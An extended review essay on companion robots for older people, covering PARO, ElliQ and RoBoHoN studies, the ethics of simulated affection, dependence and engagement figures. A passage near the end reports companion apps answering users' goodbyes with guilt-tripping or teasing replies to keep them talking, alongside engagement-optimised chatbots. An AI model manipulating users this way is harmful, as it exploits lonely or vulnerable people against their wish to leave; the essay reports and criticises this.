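Most of the observations concern PARO, the robotic seal. In *The psychosocial effects of a companion robot* (Robinson et al., 2013), a trial in Auckland, residents spent an hour with PARO twice a week for 12 weeks. Observers noted who talked and who stroked the robot, and also watched residents during ordinary activities, with and without the home's resident dog. Both the dog and the robot made the gatherings more sociable, but more residents talked about the robot than about the dog, and they did so more often.

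This comparison probably favors the robot. According to Abbott and colleagues' *How do “robopets” impact the health and well‐being of residents*, the review that also pooled the loneliness trials, staff led the PARO groups, encouraged residents to pass the seal around, and had topics ready in case residents weren't already chatting. The dog was sometimes in the room while people did other things. It might have done equally well if staff had run sessions about it.

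A Japanese study came closer to measuring human contact directly. Takanori Shibata, who invented PARO, describes the study in BBVA OpenMind's *Life Innovation with Therapeutic Robot, Paro*. Researchers left the robot on for more than nine hours a day in a public area of a care house, a kind of communal housing for older people. They interviewed residents about their social ties, filmed the shared rooms, and found that residents interacted with one another more once the robot was there. However, the study followed only about a dozen people, had no control group, and came from the robot's developers.

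In the studies Abbott and colleagues reviewed, staff found that PARO made it easier to start conversations with residents, and families welcomed having something new to talk about. One therapist saw a woman who could no longer speak stroke PARO with her husband and touch his hand. *The benefits of and barriers to using a social robot PARO* cites a Japanese study in which the robot seemed to make staff more willing to communicate and work with people with dementia.

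The effect of a companion robot probably depends a great deal on whether other people are in the room. *Increasing efficiency and well-being?* (Haltaufderheide, Lucht and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 39 reports that compared robots and similar devices with something else, or people before and after using them. Three studies of PARO, the robot seal, in groups found that people became more sociable or more actively engaged, while studies of people using it individually did not report this. A care-home resident who wants to talk about the seal can turn to the person in the next chair, whereas Rosa would have to phone someone.

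It also matters what researchers count as social interaction. Abbott and colleagues describe an Australian trial with 415 nursing-home residents who had dementia. Some spent 15 minutes with PARO three times a week, and others spent the same time with a PARO without batteries. Residents spoke to and looked at the working robot more, but this doesn't show whether their contact with people changed. If researchers count talking to a robot as social interaction, someone who gives up their friends for a robot could appear to be doing better.

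Robots can also harm relationships between people. Abbott and colleagues found reports of residents who became so attached to a robotic pet that their relationships with other residents suffered, partly because they didn't want to share it.

Shibata reports that staff at a day centre felt less stressed during five weeks with PARO robot seals, because visitors needed less supervision while they were busy with the robots. A manager could use the reduced need for supervision to give staff more time for conversation or to employ fewer staff. Defenders of care robots often promise that robots will both help users and free up scarce staff time, which Haltaufderheide and colleagues call the double-benefit argument. They found no evidence that robots had relieved staff of tasks or that staff had spent any time saved on other care. They suggest that staff may instead take on the added task of supervising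 the robot.

### What might happen in private homes

Two controlled studies in people's homes offer some evidence on whether robots replace human company. Murayama and Takase found no significant change in how often their Tokyo participants had contact with other people, though four weeks is a short time for a family to change its habits. In the South Korean study, *Effectiveness of AI Care Robots in Reducing Social Isolation, Loneliness, and Depression*, both social isolation and loneliness fell more in the robot group.

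The Korean result suggests that the robots did not leave people more cut off. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* reports that users also felt more capable, but none of the benefits they described involved seeing more people. If the isolation questionnaire asked partly about feeling cut off, a robot could improve the score without anyone visiting.

The remaining studies mostly collect people's opinions. *Large language model-supported companion robots for loneliness in older people* (Satake et al., 2026) reports on the language-model robot that older people tried in London and Osaka. Participants were concerned about its conversational flaws and worried that it might replace human contact, and they wanted control over it. The Osaka participants had it at home for a week, which is long enough to find out that it interrupts people but too short to show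 whether relatives would visit less.

Relatives have mixed feelings about companion robots. For *Distance caregiving using smart home technologies*, Tian, Dunn and colleagues (2025) interviewed 26 only children living in Europe, most of whom had parents in China. Some feared that a robot would be a hurtful gift. One thought it would be like telling his parents, "I don't want to care about you anymore, here is a robot". Another thought that talking to a robot would make the children's absence more painful.

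Others liked the idea, especially for a parent whose spouse had died. One preferred something small and furry, because a humanoid might remind older people that nobody was really there to look after them. Another would rather have paid for a human carer, whose work they could imagine as their own. These children already lived too far away to visit often, so a robot would be more likely to replace their calls, or their efforts to find their parents human company nearby.

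Du, Amirhajlou and colleagues (2025) treat the robot as a means of communication in *Beyond Companionship*. They interviewed six Germans aged 63 to 77, five of them men, about a robotic pet through which a relative could speak or move a paw. One participant said she would feel her family touching her. Another said the pet would start to feel like his son, because his son's voice would come out of it. The participants saw the pet as an addition to human contact and did not want it to justify fewer calls or visits. Du and colleagues point out that a relative could also use such a pet to snoop, so its owner should be able to see who is connected and refuse the connection.

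Nobody in that study used a working robot, and the participants came from an online forum for people interested in ageing and technology. But researchers could easily test the idea by counting the messages families already send through BOCCO emo and checking whether they phone less as a result.

Asking people about their intentions will probably underestimate displacement. If someone asked Rosa's son whether a robot should replace his calls, he would say no and mean it, yet he called less often because the robot answered the question that used to prompt his calls. Most studies also observe only the user, but relatives and services are the ones who would cut their calls and visits. Without data such as the son's phone records, a study could miss most of the displacement.

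There is decent reason to think that a robot shared by a group in a care home adds to human company. For someone living alone, a robot could add to human company or replace it, and the effect may well depend on what their family is like.

### The case against artificial company

Sparrow and Sparrow predict that financial pressure will lead care providers to replace people with robots wherever they can. They argue that older people will then get less of the human contact they need, and so will be worse off even if the robots do the chores well. John Danaher, an Irish philosopher, calls this future the "Carebot Dystopia" in an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies.

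The moral argument would apply even if the robots pleased their users. Lonely people want someone to care about them, and a robot can only behave as if it did. A user who feels cared for is therefore mistaken and has not received what they wanted. Comfort that depends on this mistake is not a real gain, and encouraging the mistake is wrong. Robert Sparrow had made a similar argument about robotic pets in *The March of the Robot Dogs* (2002), claiming that owners can benefit significantly only if they delude themselves about the relationship, and that we all have a weak duty to see the world accurately.

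The argument resembles Robert Nozick's thought experiment about an "experience machine", which could give people any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank. Many people say they would not plug in, because they want to have friends and do things, not just feel as though they did. Anyone who agrees should at least take Sparrow and Sparrow's argument seriously, although a robot that chats for an hour a day replaces much less of someone's life than the machine would.

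Sherry Turkle, a sociologist at MIT, describes watching an older woman in a care home talk to PARO about the loss of her child. The woman seemed comforted, but Turkle was troubled because the robot understood nothing about death or children, and people who could have listened stood nearby. In *Alone Together* (2011), she writes that such machines may offer "the illusion of companionship without the demands of friendship". She fears that people who get used to this will expect less from one another.

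Turkle acknowledges that robots can bring people together. She and two colleagues had earlier found that nursing-home residents interacted more when PARO was there, particularly if staff joined in. She objects to people using the robot as a substitute for listening themselves.

Sharkey and Sharkey are more concerned about the amount of contact, and they cite evidence that it affects health. In a study of 823 older people in Chicago, the lonelier ones were more likely to develop Alzheimer's disease over five years. Another study, of 2,513 Japanese-American men, found more dementia among those whose social lives had shrunk between midlife and old age. But early dementia may itself make people withdraw. Neither study shows how someone would fare if a robot replaced the missing people, and Sharkey and Sharkey acknowledge that nobody knows how far it could compensate.

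They also point out that human contact can be bad. In one story they retell, a woman visiting her husband in hospital found him almost in tears because he had been asking for a urine bottle for an hour and a half. When she told the nurse, the nurse replied that they would have changed the sheets. A robotic wheelchair that took him to the toilet would have spared him this, and some people might prefer a machine for such tasks. Several of the people Tian and colleagues interviewed felt the same about washing their parents, as long as the machine didn't look human. A user may be glad when a robot replaces a humiliating encounter, even though someone counting human contacts would record it as a loss.

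### Do users have to be deceived?

Many users know that their companion is a robot. One care-home resident in Abbott and colleagues' review said of PARO, "I know it is an inanimate object but I can't help but love her". She seems to be a counterexample to Sparrow's claim that people must delude themselves to benefit much from such robots. He might answer that her affection still involves a kind of make-believe, but so does crying over a novel, and we don't think novelists wrong their readers.

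Hardly anyone thinks a widower who talks to his dog has been tricked, even though the dog doesn't understand bereavement. The comparison with a robotic cat is imperfect, because the dog notices him and is pleased when he comes home, while the robot feels nothing.

The comparison with fiction also works better for a purring toy, which makes no claims about itself, than for a robot running on a language model. If such a robot tells Rosa that it missed her, that is, as far as anyone can tell, false. She may know this and enjoy hearing it anyway, as people enjoy a polite compliment. But after a year of hearing it every morning, she would find it harder to keep in mind that it isn't true.

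In *Robot Betrayal* (2020), Danaher doubts that a robot's apparent feelings, which are what people usually worry about, should count as deception. He is more concerned about robots that hide abilities they have, such as recording what people say. This is a practical problem with today's robots. A woman with a Hyodol doll may know that it doesn't love her without fully realising that it sends daily data to her children and social workers.

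### Could a robot be a real friend?

Danaher also argues that a robot could provide real companionship. We can't look into our human friends' minds, he says, so we judge them by how they behave over time. If a robot consistently behaved as a good friend does, we would have the same grounds for calling it one.

Critics reply that we can judge other people's feelings from their behaviour only because they resemble us. I wince when something hurts, so when another person winces I can reasonably infer they are in pain. The inference is much weaker for a robot built to sound caring, because it would sound caring whether or not it felt anything.

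Even if Danaher is right about what counts, today's robots don't behave much like friends. ElliQ can't visit Rosa in hospital or bring her soup. It never needs a favour from her, and being useful to someone is part of friendship. Its maker can change its personality with a software update. Danaher's more modest claim, that robots could complement human friendships even if they were never friends in the fullest sense, is easier to accept.

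The robot in the Tokyo trial is a difficult case for both sides. Because staff wrote its replies, users received real human attention, and Sparrow and Sparrow's objection to simulated company has much less force. But if the company later switched to a language model without telling anyone, users might notice no difference. On the Sparrows' view, they would still have lost what made the conversations worthwhile, while on Danaher's view they would have lost little, provided the model behaved as well as the staff had.

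Nancy Jecker, a bioethicist, uses the capabilities approach to defend companion robots in *You've Got a Friend in Me* (2021). This approach holds that a decent society should help everyone reach a minimum level of certain abilities, such as forming attachments, feeling emotions and playing. When people can't get human company, as when care homes shut out visitors during the pandemic, a robot may help them exercise some of these abilities. Abbott and colleagues' review gives this idea some support. Residents hugged and stroked robotic pets, and seemed to enjoy having something to look after.

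Robert Sparrow concedes in his later paper, *Robots in aged care*, that pessimism about what robots will be able to do may prove wrong. He therefore relies more on the claim that a good life includes respect and recognition from others, which he thinks robots can't provide however capable they become. Jecker and Sparrow agree that well-being is more than feeling happy, but they disagree about whether a relationship with a robot can supply any of the rest. Jecker's view seems more plausible for play and for having something to care for, and Sparrow's for recognition, since it is hard to see how a machine that recognises nobody could make Rosa rightly feel that she matters to someone.

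### What evidence could and couldn't settle

If a large trial found that people with robots received as many visits and calls as before and felt less lonely, Sparrow and Sparrow's prediction would be wrong, at least in that setting. Their moral argument would still stand, but less would be at stake, because a robot that left someone's relationships intact would be more like a hobby than a substitute for friends.

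Now suppose that visits fell by a third but people still felt less lonely. Someone who thinks well-being depends only on how life feels would call this a success. For someone who thinks it depends on getting what one wants, the answer would depend on whether Rosa wanted to stop feeling lonely or wanted her son to come round. Sparrow would say she is worse off even if she doesn't mind. A trial can't settle which view is right, but one that measured both visits and loneliness would show whether we have to choose between them.

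Many people would probably accept some mixture of the three. Slightly fewer routine check-up calls might be reasonable in exchange for a much less lonely evening, but losing a weekly visit from a close friend would not be. The total number of contacts can be misleading, because Rosa would probably care more about who stopped coming than about how many contacts she had left.

Sparrow and Sparrow propose that older people deliberate together about whether they want such robots. Surveys are a cruder way of asking them. Berridge and Zhou (2023), in *Companion robots to mitigate loneliness among older adults*, found that most of the American adults they surveyed did not expect an artificial companion to make them less lonely, and that most were uncomfortable with being allowed to believe that one was human. People who have lived with a robot might give more or less favorable answers.

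The answer also depends on what the robot is compared with. Someone who prefers a robot to an empty flat may still prefer a weekly visitor to the robot. Whether Rosa would otherwise be alone depends partly on what her son, her neighbours and her city decide to do. If she accepts a robot because nobody visits, we learn little about whether she is content without visitors.

### People with dementia

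Not every user understands that a companion robot is a machine. Abbott and colleagues' review describes a resident with dementia in an Italian nursing home who told PARO that she would put it on a leash when it grew up. When it moved its head, she told the others that it understood everything. In an American home, women often talked to PARO as if it were alive, while men tended to treat it as a toy or a tool.

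A woman with advanced dementia can't reasonably be accused of failing in a duty to see the world accurately. If anyone does wrong here, it is the people around her. There seems to be a difference between a carer who puts the robot seal in her lap and lets her interpret it as she likes, and one who insists that the seal is hungry and has been missing her. Many carers would see even the second as kind, since repeatedly correcting someone with dementia can distress them for no benefit. One relative in the review said it didn't matter whether a robotic cat was real, because it improved their father's quality of life.

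Other relatives disliked the toy-like robots, and some staff feared that residents felt treated like children. Their unease may partly concern who the person used to be. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished between people's interest in having pleasant experiences and their interest in living by their own convictions, which he thought could persist even after they forgot those convictions. For example, a retired judge who always hated pretence might now spend her afternoons cuddling a robotic seal. On Dworkin's view, the life she chose gives us a reason to take the seal away. His critics answer that she is the one who would suffer, and that her former opinions should not deprive her of the one thing that calms her. The critics seem right when the robot clearly soothes her and nothing else does, but when a visitor or some music would work as well, there is little reason to override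 what she believed.

The evidence suggests that a less deceptive object would often work nearly as well. Haltaufderheide and colleagues note that two studies found few differences between PARO and a plush toy or a switched-off PARO, although residents did engage more with the working robot. A soft toy that never moves or cries seems much less alive. If most of the comfort comes from holding something soft, the movement and cries are unnecessary.

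It isn't clear whether the people most likely to be deceived by a companion robot benefit most from it. Some studies found that people with milder dementia responded better to PARO, while another found that people with greater impairment interacted with it more. Haltaufderheide and colleagues also point to signs that some people with severe dementia may do worse, including a small trial in which they wandered more. People at that stage may be unable to say whether they want the robot, so staff have to judge from their reactions. One resident became aggressive when someone handed her PARO.

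Someone with dementia may also tell a robot things that a person ought to hear. In the American nursing home, a resident asked PARO whether its family had left it there too, then said her son had left her and she wanted to go home. A carer beside her could have comforted her or phoned her son, which PARO could not do. If she had been alone with the robot, nobody would have known what she said.

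## Can people become dependent on a companion robot?

Some people probably become dependent on a companion robot, but it is unclear how many because few robot studies have looked for dependence. Robot studies that followed people for months mostly found that they grew fond of the robot, made it part of their routine and, fairly often, got bored with it. More direct evidence from chatbot studies suggests that a few minutes of conversation a day can change whom people want to confide in, though a robot may not have the same effect as an app.

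### Telling attachment from dependence

*A five−case series of 18−month home use of a conversational companion robot* describes an 85-year-old woman with Parkinson's disease who made a cushion for her RoBoHoN, a small humanoid robot. Her son thought she had a warm rapport with it, and she wanted to keep it when the study ended. She was attached to the robot, but nothing in her case suggests that this harmed her.

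A clear example of emotional dependence is harder to find. Fortune (2023) interviewed an ElliQ user named Elicati, whose husband of 65 years had died the previous November. She wondered whether she could have got through the months of grief without the robot, because it gave her somebody to talk to. Bereaved people rely on friends, dogs and the radio in much the same way. The article mentions no signs that her reliance had become emotional dependence, such as being unable to calm down during an evening without Wi-Fi, or no longer returning her daughter's calls because she preferred ElliQ.

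Functional dependence means relying on a robot for tasks, as distinct from being emotionally attached to it. Suppose Rosa, the 83-year-old whose robot confirms her meals and pills to her son, used to keep her pills beside the kettle and never missed a dose. After a year of reminders she no longer looks at the pillbox, and when the robot breaks down she misses three doses in a week. Hung and colleagues describe a Canadian resident who avoided this kind of dependence. He enjoyed video visits with his family through a robot but expected to manage without it because he had a phone beside his bed and was used to dialling.

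Rosa might be functionally dependent on a robot she doesn't much like, while the woman who made the cushion might manage well without hers. *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses three warning signs from research on addiction: the companion dominates someone's thinking and behaviour, they need more and more of it for the same effect, and they feel bad when it stops. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, which is about chatbots, adds a loss of control over one's use.

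Missing a robot isn't enough to show that someone depends on it. *Critical Insights about Robots for Mental Wellbeing* (2025) cites children who asked their therapists "Where is the robot?" after a study as evidence of a risk of dependency, but children also ask about a class pet that is gone. It would be more worrying if they could no longer do the exercises without the robot.

### A procedure for classifying the bond

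Robotics researchers often write that people are "attached to" or have "bonded with" a machine after asking them a few questions about it. Khan and Blagrove (2026) report in *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human–Robot Dyads* that more than half of the 30 studies in an earlier review of human–robot attachment lasted less than a day. They propose four questions that researchers should answer before using such words.

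Researchers first need to establish whether Rosa has any tie to the robot at all. She must keep seeking it out after the novelty has worn off, which takes at least a few weeks, and do so by choice, not just because it holds her pill schedule. She must also say that it matters to her, and be upset when she actually loses access to it for a time. Researchers can establish all this by observation. Khan and Blagrove advise against deliberately taking robots away from older people who need assistance, so with someone like Rosa, researchers would have to wait for an outage.

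Next, researchers ask whether Rosa prefers her own robot to an identical one. They could offer her a second unit and record which she spends time with. They could also copy her robot's memories into the new unit, which is impossible with a dog. If she still preferred the old unit, she would be attached to that particular machine, whereas if she switched to the new one, she would be attached to a character that the company can copy.

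The third question is whether the robot affects Rosa's physical response to stress. Researchers might give her a mildly stressful task and test whether her heart rate or stress hormones settle faster with her own robot in the room than with a matching robot that isn't hers or no robot at all.

Finally, researchers ask whether the robot makes its owner feel secure. They might give her a very hard puzzle and see whether she keeps trying longer when her own robot is there, but not when a matching one is. They would also check whether she turns to it when she is frightened. These results count only if she has already shown a preference for that robot.

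| Verdict | What researchers must have found |
|---|---|
| Attachment (strict sense) | A tie, a preference for this robot, and use of it as a source of security |
| Affective social bond | A tie, a preference for this robot, and an effect of this robot on the body |
| Affiliative preference | A tie and a preference for this robot, but nothing more |
| Affectional tie | A tie, but no evidence on the other questions |
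| Non-specific regulation | An effect on the body, but no evidence that it depends on this particular robot |
| No relationship to classify | No demonstrated tie, often because the study was too short |

Khan and Blagrove then re-graded published studies, and none reached either of the top two verdicts. The closest was a study of owners of AIBO, Sony's robot dog, who paid outside repairers to keep their old dogs running instead of adopting a working replacement. That counts as an affiliative preference. In the Japanese care-house study of PARO, a robot seal, residents' stress hormones improved, but this showed only non-specific regulation because the residents shared two seals and nobody tested whether a particular seal mattered.

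Khan and Blagrove applied the procedure somewhat unevenly. In one study, 18 of 19 families still had the same robot four years after a six-month trial. Khan and Blagrove call this an affectional tie, even though there was no evidence of whether an interruption would upset the families. They list a robot that spent five months in a toddlers' classroom under "no relationship to classify", partly because nobody had tested for distress there either. The families had kept their robots much longer, so the different classifications may well be sensible, but they don't follow from the written rules.

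The procedure also doesn't test for dependence. Suppose Rosa panics whenever her robot is off, but any other ElliQ would calm her just as well. She would fail the second question and have neither an attachment nor a bond in Khan and Blagrove's sense, yet she would clearly be emotionally dependent. Someone who does have such a bond might be all right. Khan and Blagrove write that dependence on something non-human can be benign.

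The most worrying suggestion is that users could become dependent without noticing. If the body adjusts to a companion's regular presence, someone's sleep or resting heart rate might come to depend on the robot even while they think of it as merely pleasant. Neither a mood questionnaire nor a count of conversations would detect this. But the idea comes from research on people and animals, and no robot study has shown it.

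### What could make people rely on a robot

Several features of talking robots could encourage dependence, though nobody has isolated their effects in people's homes. The most obvious is that the robot is always available. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, point out that friends are often asleep or busy when someone needs them, while an AI system answers at once. Rosa might wake at three in the morning, worried about a hospital appointment, and talk to the robot because she doesn't want to wake her son. If that helps, she has a reason to talk to it again the next evening, when her son would have been glad to listen.

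Rosa also needn't worry about boring the robot or owing it a favour. Shi and colleagues suggest that this ease makes it feel harder to return to people, who can be tired or distracted. But people may also feel drawn to a robot that seems to need looking after. Another woman in the RoBoHoN series, who had persistent delusions about her neighbours, kept a cooling pack near her robot after it commented on the heat. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) describes users of the chatbot Replika who felt guilty about leaving it alone. Looking after a robot could give someone a welcome sense of purpose, or become hard to stop.

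A robot's memory may deepen the relationship. If the robot recalls the name of Rosa's late husband, she doesn't have to explain things again, and she may feel that it knows her. Her neighbour may have forgotten the name, and a replacement robot from another company would not have it on record. Shi and colleagues propose a legal cap on memory across conversations in emotionally supportive chats.

Robots that speak first may matter even more. The woman with the cooling pack said she talked more because the robot greeted her casually. This may be the main benefit for a withdrawn person, but it also means the user no longer has to decide to start a conversation, so how much she talks depends partly on the company's settings.

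Companies also have reasons to keep people talking. Knox and colleagues list commercial incentives and training for engagement among the possible causes of harm, but they do not test these hypotheses. They note that the developers of XiaoIce, a Chinese chatbot, explicitly optimised it for engagement. ElliQ's subscription costs the same however often someone talks to it, but the company still needs users not to cancel, and heavy use is a good selling point with public agencies.

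### Is 45 interactions a day a good sign?

ElliQ's maker lists "45+" interactions a day beside the share of users who report a better quality of life, on a page for case managers in Washington State's Medicaid programme, which covers people on low incomes. New York's Office for the Aging was also pleased with the more than 30 a day in its pilot, which it called "exceptionally high levels of engagement" in an announcement carried by Finger Lakes Daily News. The Altamont Enterprise's *State lauds use of ‘empathetic’ robots in care of elderly* adds that this came to 23 minutes a day. Hoodline's *Lonely New York Seniors Turn To Talking Robots For Company* (2026) gives a later figure of about 37 interactions a day, again in roughly 23 minutes.

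On these figures, an average interaction lasts about 40 seconds, long enough for a greeting, a pill reminder or a trivia question. Since 23 minutes a day is under 3% of a 16-hour waking day, most New York users don't seem to spend their days talking to ElliQ. But a low average doesn't rule out dependence. Compulsive phone checking also happens in short bursts, and someone might have only one conversation a day with ElliQ but be unable to sleep without it.

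The number of interactions is more informative if we know who starts them. If ElliQ begins 25 of Rosa's 30 interactions and she answers "yes, I've taken them", the count mostly reflects how often the company programmed it to speak. The company could check by halving the number of prompts for a randomly chosen group of users for a month. If Rosa were in that group and started more conversations herself, that would be evidence that she wants them.

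Averages also hide the heaviest users. Suppose 90 people interact with the robot 20 times a day and ten people do so 120 times. The ten are the ones to worry about, but the average is 30, which sounds healthy. The maker could publish how use is spread across people and whether it rises over time. Hoodline attributes the figure of 37 to active users, so it apparently excludes people who have stopped using their robot.

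Even complete logs wouldn't show whether someone is dependent on the robot. Rosa might talk to ElliQ 60 times a day because she enjoys it and still see her friends every Tuesday, while her neighbour might talk to it ten times a day and have given up seeing friends. Researchers would need to know whether users' contact with people has changed, whether they have tried to cut down and failed, and how they cope with an ordinary outage. New York has hundreds of robots in homes and could ask the people who use them. If heavy users kept up their friendships and coped well with outages, the agency would have good grounds for its enthusiasm, but if use kept climbing while visits fell, the same 30 interactions a day would be a reason for concern.

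### What long stays in the home have shown

The RoBoHoN series is one of the few studies to follow older people for more than a year. All five participants were women with mild cognitive impairment or a psychotic illness that began late in life. One used the robot every day, and her daughter felt it was like a family member. The woman with the cooling pack could forget bad things while talking to it. Only one woman declined to keep hers, because its conversation was repetitive.

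Her loneliness had fallen from 34 to 26 on the UCLA scale, the second-largest drop of the five. She had also started going to day care more often, and her family visited more. She then gave up the robot without apparent difficulty, so her case was close to the opposite of dependence.

The other four also had lower loneliness scores at 18 months than at the start, by 2 to 12 points, though the scores went up and down in between. But the starting scores are hard to interpret because the women had already had a robot for two to five months, and the researchers then took it away for two months before the main study. If some of them missed it, their starting scores would have been unusually high, and part of the later improvement would just be relief at getting it back.

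The researchers warn about dependence but didn't measure it. After about a year, they replaced the robots with a commercial version, which happened to be a little like Khan and Blagrove's test with an identical unit. Four of the five women noticed no difference, and the fifth was confused because the counter of days since activation had reset to zero. The four may have believed it was the same robot, so this doesn't show that they would have accepted any robot.

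In other studies, people lost interest. Users of Pleo, a robot dinosaur, played with it slightly less within two weeks. The RoBoHoN researchers cite a study in which Hyodol, a South Korean doll, reduced depressive symptoms at three months but not at six.

An older Dutch project put 70 rabbit-shaped Karotz robots, which read out news, weather and reminders, into homes for up to six months. In *Why Do They Refuse to Use My Robot?* (2017), De Graaf, Ben Allouch and Van Dijk collected people's reasons for refusing or abandoning the robots. They concluded that a robot must be enjoyable and easy to use at first, but that people will keep it only if it is useful. For *A phased framework for long-term user acceptance of interactive technology* (2017), the same researchers interviewed 21 users up to six times each. They completed 97 of a possible 126 interviews, partly because some people had stopped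 using the rabbit.

The same team reported in *Long-term evaluation of a social robot in real homes* (2016) that users' ratings fell at first and later rose. They attribute the rise to people coming to like the robot as it became familiar. Ratings may also have risen because people who disliked the robot dropped out before the later questionnaires.

These findings are only partly reassuring. Karotz and RoBoHoN had little to say, and at least one user quit because of the repetition. Boredom may have protected people from dependence. A robot with a language model doesn't run out of things to say in the same way, so someone who would have given up on RoBoHoN in the second month might keep using this kind of robot.

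### Lost skills and habits

No study of companion robots seems to have measured whether users lose skills or habits, though worries about dependence are common. In *Mapping Ethical Blind Spots in the Use of New Technologies*, older people and professional caregivers were among those who feared relying too heavily on care technology. The caregivers worried partly that they and their colleagues might trust the data from a wearable device and pay less attention to how patients say they feel.

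Functional dependence on a robot is less clearly harmful for older people than it might seem. According to New York's report, ElliQ users describe being better at taking their medication as one of its benefits. If Rosa's memory is failing, she would soon have needed help with her pills anyway, and relying on a robot for them is no worse than relying on glasses to read. It is worse if she could still have managed alone, or if the robot is less dependable than her pill box was. Attachment might even help, since some caregivers in *Digital Assistive Technology Acceptance and Use by Caregivers of Older Adults* found that older people were more willing to use a device once they had become fond of it.

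Losing social habits may be a bigger concern than relying on a robot for reminders. A robot can replace a pill box without much loss, but someone who stops phoning friends for a year may find it hard to start again.

### The stronger evidence comes from chatbots

The largest experiment on dependence tested ChatGPT, not a robot. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 adults, with an average age of 40, to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person a version (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) and a topic (anything they liked, a daily personal question or a daily impersonal one).

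People used the chatbot for 5.3 minutes a day on average, with individual averages ranging from 1 to 28 minutes. Those who used it for longer each day ended up lonelier, socialised less and scored higher on emotional dependence, even after the researchers allowed for their earlier scores. Older participants also tended to end up more dependent.

The study did not randomise how much time people spent with ChatGPT, however. A man whose marriage breaks down in the third week may talk to ChatGPT more and also feel lonelier, without the chatbot causing either. His score at the start of the month wouldn't reflect the breakdown. The researchers call these links correlations and don't claim that heavy use caused the harm.

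The randomised comparisons are more trustworthy, but the differences they show are small. People with a voice version scored slightly lower on dependence than people who typed, and those given personal questions scored slightly lower than those who chose their own topics. Both comparisons adjust for time spent, but the expressive voice itself led people to talk for longer (6.2 minutes a day, against 4.4 for text). Someone who types for six minutes is probably a keener user than someone who speaks for six, so the adjusted comparison is no longer between similar users.

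Loneliness and socialising both fell a little on average, but the study had no group without a chatbot, so the researchers can't tell whether ChatGPT or the time of year was responsible.

Shi and colleagues analysed another question from the same trial, so their findings aren't independent evidence. At the start and end of the month, participants said whether they would rather talk to a person or to AI about personal matters. Among those given daily personal questions, preference for people fell by 10.3% and preference for AI rose by 11.6%. The changes were smaller among people who chose their own topics, and negligible among those given impersonal questions. Because the researchers randomised the topic, personal conversation probably caused the shift. But participants only stated a preference, so we don't know whether any of them confided in their friends less.

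Personal conversation thus made people slightly less dependent by one measure and more inclined towards AI by another. Both findings can be true because the dependence questionnaire measures how much people need the chatbot and how distressed they are when it is unavailable. Someone might be calm when ChatGPT is down and still have got out of the habit of ringing a friend.

Shi and colleagues argue that people mostly become dependent gradually, without intending to. They ask for help with an email, mention that they are upset, get a kind reply, and come back. The same could happen with a robot. Rosa's son might install one to help with her pills, and within a few months she might be telling it about her marriage.

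Companies can also make it harder to stop using a companion. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested six companion apps with 1,200 short chats. In each chat, an AI model played the user for four messages, and the researchers then sent a goodbye picked at random from a prepared list. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies to the goodbye were manipulative, with rates for individual apps from 13.5% to 59%. Some tried to make the user feel guilty for leaving, and others hinted at something interesting still to come. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing, gave no manipulative replies in 200 chats, so such behaviour isn't inevitable.

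They then had 1,161 American adults chat with a bot for 15 minutes and say goodbye. After an ordinary farewell, people stayed another 16 seconds on average and sent 0.2 messages. When the bot replied that it wanted to say one more thing, they stayed 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. Curiosity and anger explained the extra engagement, but enjoyment did not. Many of those who kept writing did so out of politeness, and three-quarters repeated that they were leaving.

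An extra minute and a half isn't dependence, and another of their experiments found that such replies also make people more inclined to quit the app. But the experiments show that a machine can keep people talking after they want to stop. Nobody has reported ElliQ doing anything similar. A robot would have more opportunities to do so, because it stays in the room after the conversation ends and could call out as its owner puts on her coat.

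### Does a body make it worse?

People probably become attached to a robot more easily than to an app. An app disappears when the user closes it, but a robot stays in view all day and can detect someone coming into the kitchen. People can also stroke it, make it a cushion and show it to visitors. Khan and Blagrove report that physical robots created a stronger sense of company only when people could touch them.

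A chatbot that speaks aloud may bring its own problems. Fang and colleagues used software to classify ChatGPT's messages, and the software flagged about 14% of those in the expressive voice as ignoring the user's boundaries, against 3% in text. They suspect the voice system sometimes interrupted people.

On the other hand, Rosa can take a phone everywhere, but she can't take ElliQ to bed, on the bus or to her sister's house. Her son can also see the robot and hear her talking to it, whereas he might never learn about an app. Fang and colleagues similarly suggest that people disclosed more in text because typing is more private. Their result on voice suggests that a more human-like machine doesn't automatically create more dependence, though a result for a voice in a phone may not apply to a robot with a body.

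Khan and Blagrove predict that a robot people can't touch would affect the body in the same ways as a chatbot, and that only contact would make a difference. If so, a tabletop robot such as ElliQ should be no riskier than an app with the same software. That seems a little optimistic, because it leaves out the robot's ability to see its owner and speak first. Researchers could test this by putting the same language model in a robot and in a phone for several months, and varying whether each one starts conversations. Until then, it is reasonable to worry more about how a robot behaves than about whether it has a body.

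### Talking toys

Children may be more vulnerable than adults, and companies already sell them talking companions. Knox and colleagues mention Curio, whose cuddly toys use a language model to talk to children as young as three. Khan and Blagrove warn that young children are still learning whom to turn to for comfort and how to calm themselves, and that nobody has examined how talking machines might affect this learning in the long term. In one study they describe, families had a robot at home for a week, and children touched it more while separated, which may mean that they sought comfort from it. But the researchers didn't offer a second robot for comparison, so any soft moving object might have had the same effect. Children have long loved teddy bears, and many were upset when their Tamagotchis, the digital pets of the 1990s, died of neglect. A talking bear can also tell a child that it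 is sad when she leaves, and a three-year-old has little reason to doubt it.

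## What happens when the robot is taken away?

Most older people who lose a companion robot probably miss it for a few days and then get used to its absence, but a few feel worse for a month or longer. The evidence for this is mainly a Japanese pilot study of 13 people. Children may be more upset by the loss, though the evidence on them comes largely from news reports and videos that families posted online.

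### How a robot leaves

Some people lose their robot because a study ends and the researchers collect it. Participants usually know from the start that this will happen, although someone with a failing memory may not remember agreeing to it. Others lose theirs for financial reasons. An ElliQ owner who could no longer afford the subscription would be left with a robot that no longer talks. If a state stopped funding its programme, hundreds of people could lose their robots in the same month.

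When a company shuts down its servers, robots that depend on them can stop working, even if their owners bought them outright. Robots that need no server, such as the Joy for All cat, avoid this risk.

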